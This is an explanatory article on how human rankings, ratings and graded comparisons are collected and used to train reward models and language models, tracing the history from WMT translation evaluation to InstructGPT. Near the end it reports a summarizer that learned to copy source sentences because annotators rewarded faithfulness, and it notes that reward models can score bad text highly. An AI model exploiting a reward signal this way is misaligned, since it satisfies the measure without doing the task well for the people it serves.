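# One-to-five human rankings as training data for language models, and their limits

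## What does it mean to judge answers from one to five?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast body of writing, and a model with only that training may treat a question as the start of a list of questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) describes a model that continues a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. To train such a model to answer well, developers need a measure of a good answer, which nobody has managed to write as a formula. But people can often recognise a good answer, and in *Preference Data*, the book's chapter on collecting judgments, Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

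Developers pay or recruit people to judge what models write. These people are called *annotators* (some papers say labelers or raters), and each output they judge is a *response*. Developers usually train on these judgments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that already replies to instructions. That model writes several responses to each prompt, and annotators judge them. Developers use the judgments to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number for quality. The language model being trained, called the *policy*, then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and can give high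 scores to text that isn't good.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used their rankings on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In that stage the reward model's score replaces the annotators' judgment, so anything an annotator noticed but had no place to record on the form will probably never affect the policy. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and other AI models supply many of the judgments that people once gave.

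### Three uses of the same five numbers

Suppose a user asks a model how to get a red wine stain out of a white cotton shirt, and the model writes five responses. Response A is clear and complete. B and C are correct and about equally useful. D is correct but a little wordy. E recommends soaking the shirt in bleach mixed with ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas.

An annotator who *ranks* the five answers gives each one its place in order from best to worst, so A gets 1, B and C tie at 2, D gets 4 and E gets 5.

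An annotator who *rates* responses scores each one separately on a fixed scale. On Lambert's sample scale, 5 means excellent, 4 good, 3 okay, 2 poor and 1 very poor. The annotator might give response A a 5, B, C and D a 4 each, and E a 1.

In a *graded comparison*, the annotator sees two responses and records which is better and by how much. On a five-point version, 1 means the first response is much better, 2 that it is better, 3 that the two tie, 4 that the second is better, and 5 that the second is much better. An annotator who thinks response A is much better than response E enters 1 if A is shown first and 5 if E is shown first.

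A "1" in a file of judgments can mean the best response of five, a very poor response, or a strong preference for whichever response came first. These meanings can be confused in practice. Ouyang and colleagues had their annotators rate every response from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), then, on the next screen, sort the same responses into slots that ran from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)" in the published screenshot. A strong response therefore got a high rating but a low rank number.

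The term *Likert scale* adds to the confusion. In 1932 the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced a questionnaire format in which people respond to a statement by picking one of five options, from strong approval to strong disapproval, with "undecided" in the middle. Strictly, the Likert scale is the total over a whole set of such items, but researchers now apply the name to almost any short row of ordered options. In this loose sense, Ouyang and colleagues use it for their quality rating of a single response, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for graded comparisons with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The graded comparison is arguably closer to Likert's design, since its options run symmetrically outward from a neutral middle. Lambert notes that its result is also stored as a single integer, much like a rating, so one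 can't tell the two formats apart without knowing whether the integer belongs to one response or to a pair.

Some early work on language models graded comparisons on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, so annotators had to favor one answer.

### What each format keeps and loses

Five responses make ten pairs, because each can be paired with four others and this counts every pair twice. K responses make K(K−1)/2 pairs. The table shows how much of the annotator's opinion about the wine stain each format preserves. It includes two simpler formats, the *pairwise comparison*, in which the annotator only names the better of two responses, and the *best-of-K choice*, in which the annotator only picks the best of the K.

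| Format | What the annotator enters | Pairs with a winner (of 10) | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A 1, B 2, C 2, D 4, E 5 | 9, plus one tie | The size of the gaps; whether any response is good |
| Ratings | A 5, B 4, C 4, D 4, E 1 | 7, plus three ties | Differences smaller than one point |
| Best-of-five choice | A | 4 | The order of B, C, D and E |
| Pairwise comparison of D and E | D | 1 | A, B and C; the size of the gap |
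| Graded comparison of D (first) and E | 1 | 1 | A, B and C; whether either response is good |

The ranking gives the most complete account of the order. A beats four responses, B and C each beat D and E, and D beats E, which makes nine wins, with B and C tied. The ranking is also consistent by construction, because an annotator who places A above B and B above D has also placed A above D. Separate pairwise comparisons can instead put A above B, B above D, and D above A. But the ranking doesn't record the size of the gaps. D and E are one place apart, as two responses that differ by a comma could be. It also doesn't measure absolute quality, since five dangerous responses or five excellent ones could equally be ranked from 1 to 5.

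The places themselves depend partly on how ties are numbered. When B and C tie for second, the five places can be written as 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 or as 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, or B and C can each get the average place of 2.5. The order is the same in each case, but arithmetic on the places, such as a model's average place, can give different results. Ties also require a decision at the training stage. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark ties and then dropped the tied pairs before training, which would leave nine of the ten pairs in this example.

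Unlike the ranking, the ratings show that E is three points below D and that the other responses, which score 4 or 5, are good by the scale's definitions. But the ratings don't show that the annotator considers D slightly worse than B and C. The annotator judges the difference to be less than a full point, so all three receive a 4.

Pairwise comparisons record only that D is better than E and that A is better than D. The two results have the same form, although E is hazardous and both A and D are usable. A graded comparison would show this difference, with a 1 for D against E and perhaps a 2 for A against D.

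### Ordinal and cardinal feedback

Feedback is *ordinal* if it gives only an order and *cardinal* if it also gives amounts. Rankings and pairwise comparisons are ordinal, but ratings are harder to classify. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) treats direct scores as cardinal and comparisons as ordinal, which is a common distinction. Statisticians often treat ratings as ordinal too, because a 4 is above a 3 but nobody has established that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2. Afsharrad and colleagues also list one-to-five star ratings as ordinal data, and they treat graded comparisons as ordered categories whose boundaries a model should learn from the data.

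Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that an ordinary Likert rating is not truly cardinal, because a score of 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than a 5. This test is stricter than necessary for their own argument. Adding a constant to every score would not change which model comes out ahead, so equal steps between scores would be enough. But a five-point scale does not guarantee equal steps either. Taken literally, the ratings above imply that replacing E with D is worth exactly three times as much as replacing D with A, and few annotators who wrote 1, 4 and 5 would agree.

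The size of an improvement matters because training a model involves trade-offs between prompts. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a critical medical error on one of three prompts, an improvement worth 100 units, while another improves each of the other two prompts by 0.2 units. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first has the larger total improvement, 100 units to 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always pick the most preferred model. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often ordinal data misleads in practice. It is also not an argument for five-point ratings, since Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators to put a sum of money on each improvement.

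Sorting answers by their ratings doesn't always give the same order as comparing them directly. An annotator who sees D alone while feeling generous one morning may give it a 5, see B alone that afternoon and give it a 3, and still prefer B when the two appear side by side. Scores can be sorted into an order but not recovered from one, yet this makes ratings the richer data only if scoring and comparing suffer from the same kind of random error. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows through experiments that they do not, so finding out whether sorted ratings or direct rankings work better requires testing both.

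### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

A reward model has to return a number for each response, yet most of its training data consists of choices. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a score *r* and states the chance that a judge will prefer one item to another:

P(A preferred to D) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(D)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(D)))

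If A has a score of 2 and D a score of 1, the chance that an annotator prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73%. If E has a score of −2, the gap between D and E is 3, and the chance that an annotator prefers D is 95%. When two responses have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 for A and D would also give 73%. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no natural zero and cannot by itself show that a response is good.

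In training, developers use the formula in reverse, starting with the choices and looking for the scores that would make them most likely. A ranking can be used in the same calculation once it is split into pairs. The formula was built for two-way choices, as Afsharrad and colleagues stress, and cannot represent a tie or "much better".

Under Bradley–Terry, a large gap between the reward model's scores for two responses means that annotators would choose the same one nearly every time. Because the scores look like amounts, the gap can be misread as a measure of how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerously wrong medical advice. Almost everyone would prefer the corrected version in either case, so the formula assigns the two corrections about the same value. They add that real datasets typically contain only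 one comparison for any given pair, so the data don't show how often annotators would prefer one response to the other. The reward model can then estimate the gap only by generalising from choices between other responses.

### How far annotators agree

Judgments are useful for training only if they reflect something more stable than one person's mood, so studies report how often annotators agree with one another, or with their own earlier judgments of the same item. The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of judgments that match. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

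How good that is depends on what guessing would achieve. Two people who toss coins between two responses will agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa*, a measure for two annotators, corrects for this by taking the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was available above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, zero means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less. If chance agreement is 50%, an observed agreement of 72.6% gives a kappa of 0.45. With three equally likely options, one of them a tie, chance agreement falls to 33% and the same percentage gives 0.59. A shared bias raises chance agreement and so lowers kappa. If two annotators each choose the longer response 90% of the time regardless of quality, they will agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so an observed agreement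 of 82% gives a kappa of zero.

Basic kappa gives every mismatch the same weight, which suits a choice between two responses but not a five-point scale, where 4 against 5 is a much smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. *Krippendorff's alpha* takes distance into account. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For ratings, analysts often use the squared difference, so 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. Alpha can also be used with more than two annotators and with missing judgments. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.8, but accepts values down to about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Judgments of quality may fall short of that even when annotators are careful, because people differ in what they want from an answer.

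The measures can give very different results on the same data. Suppose a second annotator rates the five wine-stain responses 4, 4, 3, 5 and 1, where the first gave 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1. They match only on B and E, so percentage agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.12. Alpha with squared differences is 0.85, because the mismatches are all of one point while the ratings range from 1 to 5. Nearly all of that 0.85 comes from E, the dangerous response, which both annotators rated 1. Without E, alpha drops to 0.09, because the annotators hardly agree about the other four.

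## Where did one-to-five judgments of machine-written text come from?

Machine translation researchers collected one-to-five judgments for years before anyone ranked a chatbot's answers. Their task resembled the wine-stain example, with the sentence to translate as the prompt and translations from several systems as the responses. Most sentences have many acceptable translations, so a program can't simply mark a translation right or wrong. BLEU, the automatic measure most researchers relied on, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a *reference translation* written by a person, so it can give a good translation a lower score for using different words.

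The fullest record of human judgments comes from WMT, a yearly contest that began in 2006 as the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation and later became the Conference on Machine Translation. Research groups and companies translate the same texts, and the organisers recruit people to judge the translations. WMT started with ratings, changed to rankings and then went back to ratings on a finer scale. The organisers published the raw judgments, so outsiders could check how much the results depended on the judging method.

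### Ratings for adequacy and fluency

*Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reported on the first contest, in which annotators scored each translation from 1 to 5 for *adequacy* and *fluency*. Adequacy is how much of the reference translation's meaning the machine's version keeps, where 5 meant all, 4 most, 3 much, 2 little and 1 none. Fluency is the quality of the language. For translations into English, 5 meant flawless, 4 good, 3 non-native, 2 disfluent and 1 incomprehensible. The Linguistic Data Consortium had written both scales for a contest run by NIST, the US standards institute.

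The adequacy and fluency scores are both ratings, since each applies to a single translation and 5 is the best. But annotators saw several translations at once. The form in *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) has a row for each of five systems, with five boxes for adequacy and five for fluency, so an annotator could easily rate one translation by comparing it with the next.

Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) reported in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* that organisers asked annotators to score translations from 1 to 5 for adequacy and fluency, but gave them no guidance on how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors separate a 3 from a 4. Some annotators invented rules of thumb, and others used the scale to rank the translations against each other. The adequacy and fluency scores also tended to rise and fall together, which made Callison-Burch and colleagues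 suspect that people could not really separate the two.

For the 2007 contest, the organisers therefore tried ranking alongside the ratings. More than 100 people spent 330 hours producing over 81,000 judgments. Each batch of work had five screens for rating translations, five for ranking whole sentences, and ten for ranking only a highlighted phrase within each sentence. To measure agreement, the organisers gave each annotator 10% of the items twice and drew 40% from a pool that all annotators shared.

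| Judgment | Two annotators agree | Kappa | One annotator agrees on a repeat | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency rating | 40.0% | 0.25 | 63.0% | 0.54 |
| Adequacy rating | 38.0% | 0.23 | 57.4% | 0.47 |
| Fluency ratings, read only as an order | 52.0% | 0.28 | 69.0% | 0.54 |
| Adequacy ratings, read only as an order | 53.8% | 0.31 | 69.6% | 0.54 |
| Ranking of sentences | 58.2% | 0.37 | 74.9% | 0.62 |
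| Ranking of phrases | 69.3% | 0.54 | 82.5% | 0.74 |

Agreement is much higher for ranking than for rating here, partly because the two tasks define a match differently. Two annotators who rate a translation 3 and 4 count as disagreeing, while two who rank only have to agree on which of two translations is better, or that the two tie. The middle rows give a fairer comparison because Callison-Burch and colleagues reduced the ratings there to the same three outcomes. Ranking whole sentences still has higher agreement, at 58% compared with 52% or 54% for the ratings.

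Annotators took an average of 26 seconds per translation to enter ratings and 20 seconds to rank, which Callison-Burch and colleagues counted as a further advantage of ranking. But the 26 seconds covered two ratings, one for adequacy and one for fluency, so a single rating was probably quicker than a rank. The study gives good reason to replace those two vague scales, but it is weaker evidence that people rank better than they rate.

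The organisers dropped the ratings the next year. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reports that ranking had become slightly faster, at 18 seconds per translation, but no more reliable, with a kappa of 0.37 between annotators. When annotators only had to say whether the translation of a short phrase was acceptable, they took 8.5 seconds and reached a kappa of 0.64. The organisers wondered whether ranking whole sentences was too complex, since one translation may get the grammar right and another the vocabulary. They kept sentence ranking because judgments of phrases were a poor guide to the quality of sentences.

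Callison-Burch and colleagues also noted that rankings can't be reused after developers change a system, because the old rankings don't cover its new translations. Reward models get around this problem in language model training.

### Five translations on one screen

Sentence ranking remained WMT's main method until 2016. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) describes the task as it was in 2010. An annotator saw a source sentence, a reference translation, and the outputs of five systems, and was told only to rank the outputs from best to worst. The annotator gave each output one of five rank labels. Ties were allowed, but five labels were enough to rank all five outputs without them.

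Each complete screen ranked five systems, which gave ten pairwise results. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) reproduces a German-to-English screen from 2010 on which the systems received the labels 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Those labels give nine wins and one tie, the same as the wine-stain ranking.

On the screen that Lopez reproduces, 1 is the best rank, but the ranking form printed in the 2007 report labels 1 "Worst" and 5 "Best". A file of WMT ranks from 2007 could therefore look just like a file of ratings, even though a 5 meant only that a translation was the best on its screen.

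Most contests had more than five entrants, so the organisers drew five at random for each screen. They also hid the human reference translation among the machine outputs, which let them spot annotators who clicked at random, because those annotators would fail to rank it highly. In 2010 annotators judged the human translation at least as good as the translation it was compared with in 96% of comparisons.

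### How rankings became league tables

To get an overall result, the organisers split every ranking into pairs and gave each system a score:

score = (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A system that won 40 of its comparisons, tied 20 and lost 40 would score 60%. The formula counts a tie as a win for both sides, so it favors systems that tie more often than others. Bojar and colleagues found such a difference among the English-to-Czech systems of 2010. CU-BOJAR, which Bojar had built at Charles University in Prague, tied in about a fifth of its comparisons, while PC-TRANS, a commercial program built on quite different resources, tied in about an eighth.

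| Treatment of ties | CU-BOJAR | PC-TRANS |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wins (the official rule) | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Count as failures to win | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Left out | 56.7% | 56.6% |

All three rows use the same human judgments, but the official rule puts CU-BOJAR ahead, the stricter rule puts PC-TRANS ahead, and leaving ties out makes the two practically equal. Bojar and colleagues recommended leaving ties out because the official rule rewards a system for resembling its competitors. Several entrants often used the same free translation software, so their outputs were similar and they tied.

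A system's score also depended on which opponents it faced. Lopez gives an example with four systems, A to D, in which A is the best and D the worst. B loses to A three times, beats C once and beats D once, so it wins two comparisons out of five and scores 40%. C loses once to A and once to B but beats D twice, so it wins two out of four and scores 50%. C finishes above B, although B won their only meeting, because B happened to face A more often.

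The hidden human translation was harder to beat than any system's output, so a system compared with it unusually often should have scored lower. Bojar and colleagues found this effect in some language pairs. For English to German, the correlation between a system's share of screens with the human translation and its score was −0.43, but for Spanish to English it was +0.34, and across all language pairs it was close to zero. The organisers could easily remove this source of error by leaving the human translation out of the scores, but the evidence doesn't show that the error often changed the results.

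### What the annotators disagreed about

Better ways of calculating scores could not make the judgments themselves more reliable. Across all languages in 2010, the kappa between annotators was 0.49, higher than in 2007 and 2008. But the human translations hidden among the machine output had inflated it, since nearly everyone agrees that a person's translation beats a machine's. When Bojar and colleagues excluded these translations, kappa fell to 0.44. It fell to 0.40 when they also stopped assuming that wins, losses and ties were equally likely and used the rates at which annotators chose them.

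Agreement fell as sentences got longer and was reasonably high only for sentences of up to ten words. Half of the test sentences had 20 or more. An annotator ranking five long translations has to keep track of many small errors and weigh them against one another, so Bojar and colleagues suggested showing fewer translations at a time or cutting long sentences into parts.

One of their examples is hard to explain by differences in taste. Two systems translated "It's not completely ideal" into the same Czech sentence. One annotator, who saw both translations on the same screen, labelled them 2 and 5. When shown that screen again, the annotator labelled them 5 and 4.

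In other cases the annotators had good reasons to disagree. An English test sentence said that a company called FCC had awarded a tunnel in Slovenia for 64 million, while the Czech reference translation said that FCC *was awarded* the tunnel. Both sentences were probably translated from a Spanish original. Two systems translated the English faithfully. Of the six people who judged their output, three compared it with the English and marked both translations as fine, and three compared it with the Czech reference and marked both as wrong.

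Those six people took part in a test of whether comparing two systems directly would show which was better. On the 81 screens where both appeared, CU-TECTO, another system from Charles University, had beaten CU-BOJAR 37 times, lost 29 times and tied 15 times, yet CU-TECTO's official score was lower. Bojar and colleagues took the 63 different sentences on those screens and asked the systems' two main authors to compare the translations without knowing which was which. Each slightly preferred the output of his own system. Four more people then judged the same sentences. In total, the six judges chose CU-BOJAR 125 times and CU-TECTO 118 times, and they judged both translations fine or both wrong 135 times. All six agreed on only 24% of the sentences.

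Kappa between pairs of these annotators averaged about 0.41, no better than in the five-way ranking. The test was small, its sentences were not chosen to be representative, and two of the judges had a stake in the result. Still, it suggests that showing fewer translations would not by itself have made people agree, especially about two systems of similar quality with different faults. CU-TECTO, for instance, produced more grammatical Czech, but its word choice was worse.

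### Going round in circles

Lopez asked whether the judgments were consistent enough to support any overall ranking of the systems. For each pair of systems, he checked which had won more of their direct comparisons, then looked for an order that agreed with all of these results. No such order exists if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

He found cycles of this kind in 16 of the 25 WMT contests he examined from 2010 and 2011. Eight of the nine contests without a cycle were small, with two to eight systems each. In the ninth, English to Czech in 2011, a consistent order existed, but the official formula did not produce it. CU-MARECEK had won its direct comparison with every other system, but the formula ranked it third.

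When a cycle rules out a perfect order, one can still look for the order that contradicts the fewest judgments. Mathematicians call this the *minimum feedback arc set* problem. It becomes very hard as the number of systems grows, because 20 systems can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, but the WMT data contained few enough cycles for a computer to solve all 25 contests in minutes. Lopez weighted each pairwise result by its margin, so an order that contradicted a 10–4 result received a penalty of 6. His orders had a total penalty of 396, compared with 1,140 for the official formula and 979 for the formula without ties that Bojar and colleagues preferred.

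The cycles do not prove that people have circular preferences, because each annotator's ranking of a screen is consistent by construction. Cycles can appear only when the organisers add up rankings of different sentences by different people. In the worst contest, French to English in 2010, many of the results that the best order had to overrule were decided by a margin of one judgment, which a few more screens could have reversed. Lopez did not consider his method a cure, and he recommended that WMT reconsider whether it needed a complete order of systems.

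The organisers came to agree. In the slides for a later contest, WMT's *translation task*, they called a total ranking "somewhat bogus", citing Lopez's cycles and the similarity of many systems. From 2014 to 2016 they fed the pairwise results into TrueSkill, which Microsoft had developed to rate players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill treats each comparison as a game and estimates each system's strength, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It adjusts the estimate more after a surprising result, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. The organisers repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the judgments and noted the range of places in which each system finished. They put systems with overlapping ranges in the same cluster, and all systems in a cluster shared a place.

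### Back to scoring one translation at a time

In 2017 WMT replaced ranking as its main method with *direct assessment*, which returned to scores. It had tried this method alongside ranking the year before. An annotator sees one translation and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well it expresses the meaning of the reference or the source. The organisers then correct for strict and generous annotators by converting each score into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that annotator's average. For an annotator who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, a score of 80 becomes +1. The average score and the average z-score have been the main results since then, according to Machine Translate's *Human evaluation metrics*.

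Direct assessment avoids several of the problems with ranking. A system's score no longer depends on which systems it is compared with, nobody has to decide how to count ties, and averages can't form a cycle. But it brings back a weakness of the five-point scales, which is that one person's 70 may be another's 85. The z-score corrects for this only if annotators differ in a consistent way, for example by being strict throughout.

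WMT has since asked annotators to find the errors as well. In the 2025 contest, professional annotators used Error Span Annotation for most languages (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). They highlighted each faulty passage, marked the error as minor or major, and then gave the whole text a score from 0 to 100. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which the annotator also assigns each error to a category and a formula computes the score from the list of errors. Both methods require annotators to look for specific faults before the text is scored, which partly answers the 2007 complaint that nobody had told annotators what a 3 meant.

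Human judgment still changed the results in 2025. Automatic measures ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one language pair, but annotators placed it well below the best systems. The human reference translations reached the top cluster in only six of 15 language pairs. In 2010, the organisers could treat anyone who ranked the human translation low as careless, but that check would now flag many careful annotators.

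### Metrics trained on human orders

WMT collected judgments to compare systems, but the same data could train a program to judge translations. In *Sentence Level Machine Translation Evaluation as a Ranking Problem* (2007), Ye, Zhou and Lin trained a program to rank several translations of a sentence. The program scored each translation using features such as its BLEU score and the grammatical relations it shared with the reference translation. Training adjusted the weight of each feature until better translations scored higher.

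Ye and colleagues derived rankings from existing 1-to-5 fluency ratings rather than asking annotators to rank texts. They kept only the order of the ratings because agreement on the ratings themselves was worse than chance, with a negative kappa. The order seemed more stable, since two annotators directly contradicted each other on only 7% of pairs. But keeping only the order made the disagreement less visible without removing much of it. The annotators gave the same verdict, including ties, on just 45% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three outcomes.

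The trained program followed the human order more closely than BLEU did. In one test, on three machine translations and one human translation of each sentence, adding grammatical relations to BLEU raised the average correlation with the human order from 0.31 to 0.49. In a test on other data, with machine translations only, the same addition raised it from 0.29 to just 0.32. Developers needed help with the harder task, telling good machine translations from slightly worse ones.

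Duh (2008), in *Ranking vs. Regression in Machine Translation Evaluation*, trained programs on 1,504 sets of translations from the 2007 WMT contest that people had ranked. Duh expected rankings to be cheaper and more reliable than scores, and cited other researchers who already argued for comparing two translations at a time. He trained one program to reproduce the order within each set and another, using the same features, to predict a number for each translation. The two performed almost equally well on new data, with average correlations with the human order of 0.25 and 0.24 respectively.

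Duh got a much larger improvement by adding features that compared a translation with the others in its set, such as whether it shared more words with the reference than any other did. These raised the correlation to 0.42. Some source sentences are so easy that every translation scores well on BLEU, and the new features corrected for this by describing only the differences within the set. But they can be computed only when there are other translations to compare with. A reward model that scores a single response can't use them, so it has to learn how hard each prompt is.

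Duh's program also took part in the 2008 WMT contest for automatic measures and did poorly. For translations into English, its ordering of whole systems had a correlation of 0.21 with the order from human sentence rankings, compared with 0.61 for BLEU and 0.81 for the best measure. On individual pairs of translations, it picked the human favorite 49% of the time, which is about chance, but even the best measure reached only 56%. Other researchers continued with the idea. *Trained Metrics*, a bibliography of such programs, lists one from 2014 called BEER, short for "BEtter Evaluation as Ranking".

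Like later reward models, these programs learned from human judgments and scored translations that nobody had judged. But they needed a reference translation for comparison, so they could only score translations of sentences that a person had already translated. These studies also used the programs only to evaluate translation systems, not to train them.

### Five stars from online shoppers

A later experiment used ratings to change a translation system directly. The online marketplace eBay automatically translated product titles and let users rate the translations from one to five stars. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) discusses this earlier project, which Kreutzer and Riezler had also worked on. The project had about 148,000 ratings for some 70,000 titles, or about two per title.

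The researchers worked from a fixed log of titles, translations and stars. The learning algorithm used the users' stars as the reward, in place of a reward model's scores, and made highly rated translations more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Each user had seen only one translation of a title, so a two-star rating showed that something was wrong with it but not what would have been better.

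Shoppers' star ratings of translated product titles did not improve the translation system. The researchers suspected that the ratings were at fault, not the algorithm, because similar methods had worked on product titles when a computer simulated the feedback. This is reasonable evidence, but an algorithm is more likely to succeed with simulated feedback, because that feedback is consistent and measures exactly the similarity to a reference translation that researchers later use to test the system. A shopper's stars may reflect the product, the photo or the price, and few shoppers can check a translated title against the original.

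The project had more success with feedback that users gave unintentionally, through their behavior when searching for products. Kreutzer and colleagues then ran a controlled study in which bilingual students gave much higher-quality five-point ratings, and the translation system did improve. The failure with eBay's stars is therefore evidence about careless or confused ratings from the public, not about five-point scales in general.

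### Scoring a chatbot's possible replies

People also gave one-to-five scores to chatbot replies before large language models became dominant. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms' entry in the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for systems that chat with people through its voice assistant. MILABOT contained 22 programs, some with hand-written rules and some with neural networks, that could each propose a reply. Another program chose which proposal to speak aloud.

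To train this selector, the team showed crowd workers a conversation with four possible replies and asked them to rate each reply for appropriateness. A 1 meant inappropriate or senseless, a 3 acceptable and a 5 excellent. As on WMT's early forms, annotators rated each response individually but could see the others. The team collected about 200,000 ratings and used them to train a neural network, similar to later reward models, that predicted the rating of a new reply.

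The team then tested several selectors on Alexa users, who rated the whole conversation from one to five at the end. A selector that always chose the reply with the highest predicted rating averaged 2.80, no better than the 2.86 for a simple rule that used two of the 22 programs. Another selector, trained by reinforcement learning in simulated conversations with rewards based on the same crowd ratings, averaged 3.15. In later rounds, however, it did about as well as a selector trained on the users' own scores for whole conversations, so its early lead may have been partly luck.

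The crowd workers had judged each reply by whether it suited the conversation so far. A safe, dull reply can score well by that standard but leave the user with nothing to say next, which may be why the highest-rated replies did not make conversations better. Reinforcement learning could take later turns into account, but in MILABOT it only changed which reply the selector picked, and the 22 programs that wrote the replies were not trained on the ratings.

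## How did people rank several answers to train the first instruction-following models?

Two years after MILABOT, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human judgments to train the program that writes the text (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). They started from a version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage but had not been trained to follow instructions. Their procedure became the basis for InstructGPT.

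### Picking the best of four

GPT-2 had four tasks. In two of them, it continued a short passage from a book, and annotators looked for the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive" continuation. In the other two, it summarized news articles or posts from the discussion site Reddit. For every task, an annotator read one text and four responses and picked the best. This choice compares the best response with each of the other three, but leaves the other three pairs unranked. The team first tried ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up.

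Showing four responses together lets an annotator read the prompt once for several comparisons. Articles were up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and summaries up to 75. At those lengths, an annotator who compares two summaries of each of three articles reads 1,950 tokens to produce three comparisons. Choosing the best of four summaries of one article also produces three comparisons, but requires reading only 800 tokens. The real saving is smaller, because all three comparisons have the same winner and so give the reward model less information than three separate ones would.

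Scale AI, a company that supplies human judgments, recruited the annotators. It first taught the task to a small trusted group, using written instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had judged. It then gave the freelancers items on which the trusted group agreed, mixed in with their other work, and dropped those who did badly on them. For 5% of the questions, five different annotators each gave an answer, and two of the researchers later answered a sample of those questions.

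| Who is compared | Same choice, positive continuations | Kappa | Same choice, Reddit summaries | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 0.49 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Two annotators | 38% | 0.17 | 46% | 0.28 |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% | 0.25 | 38% | 0.17 |

The kappas here use 25% as the rate at which two people guessing among four responses would agree. The table follows the breakdown in the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators. Either way, the hired annotators were much less consistent than the researchers, who disagreed with each other on almost two questions in five.

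Part of the disagreement comes from the format. All four responses often came from the same model, so two of them could be about equally good. If two annotators both reject the two bad responses but pick different good ones, they still count as disagreeing. Agreement rates from best-of-four choices therefore aren't directly comparable to those from pairwise comparisons.

The noisy choices were good enough for the simpler tasks. After the model was trained on 5,000 of them, a majority of three annotators preferred its positive continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Models trained on 20,000 choices did about equally well. GPT-2 had probably already learned to tell cheerful prose from gloomy prose, so the annotators only had to show which kind they wanted.

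### The summarizer that learned to copy

Training the model to summarize took up to 60,000 human choices. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. But the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% of the time for news. A simple rule that copies the first three sentences of any text beat the trained model 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

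The researchers told annotators to mark down summaries containing information that was not in the original text, but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true to its source, so annotators who chose a copied summary over a false one were following the instructions. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, only 8 and 19 were accurate. Its errors often came from swapping names or running separate sentences together.

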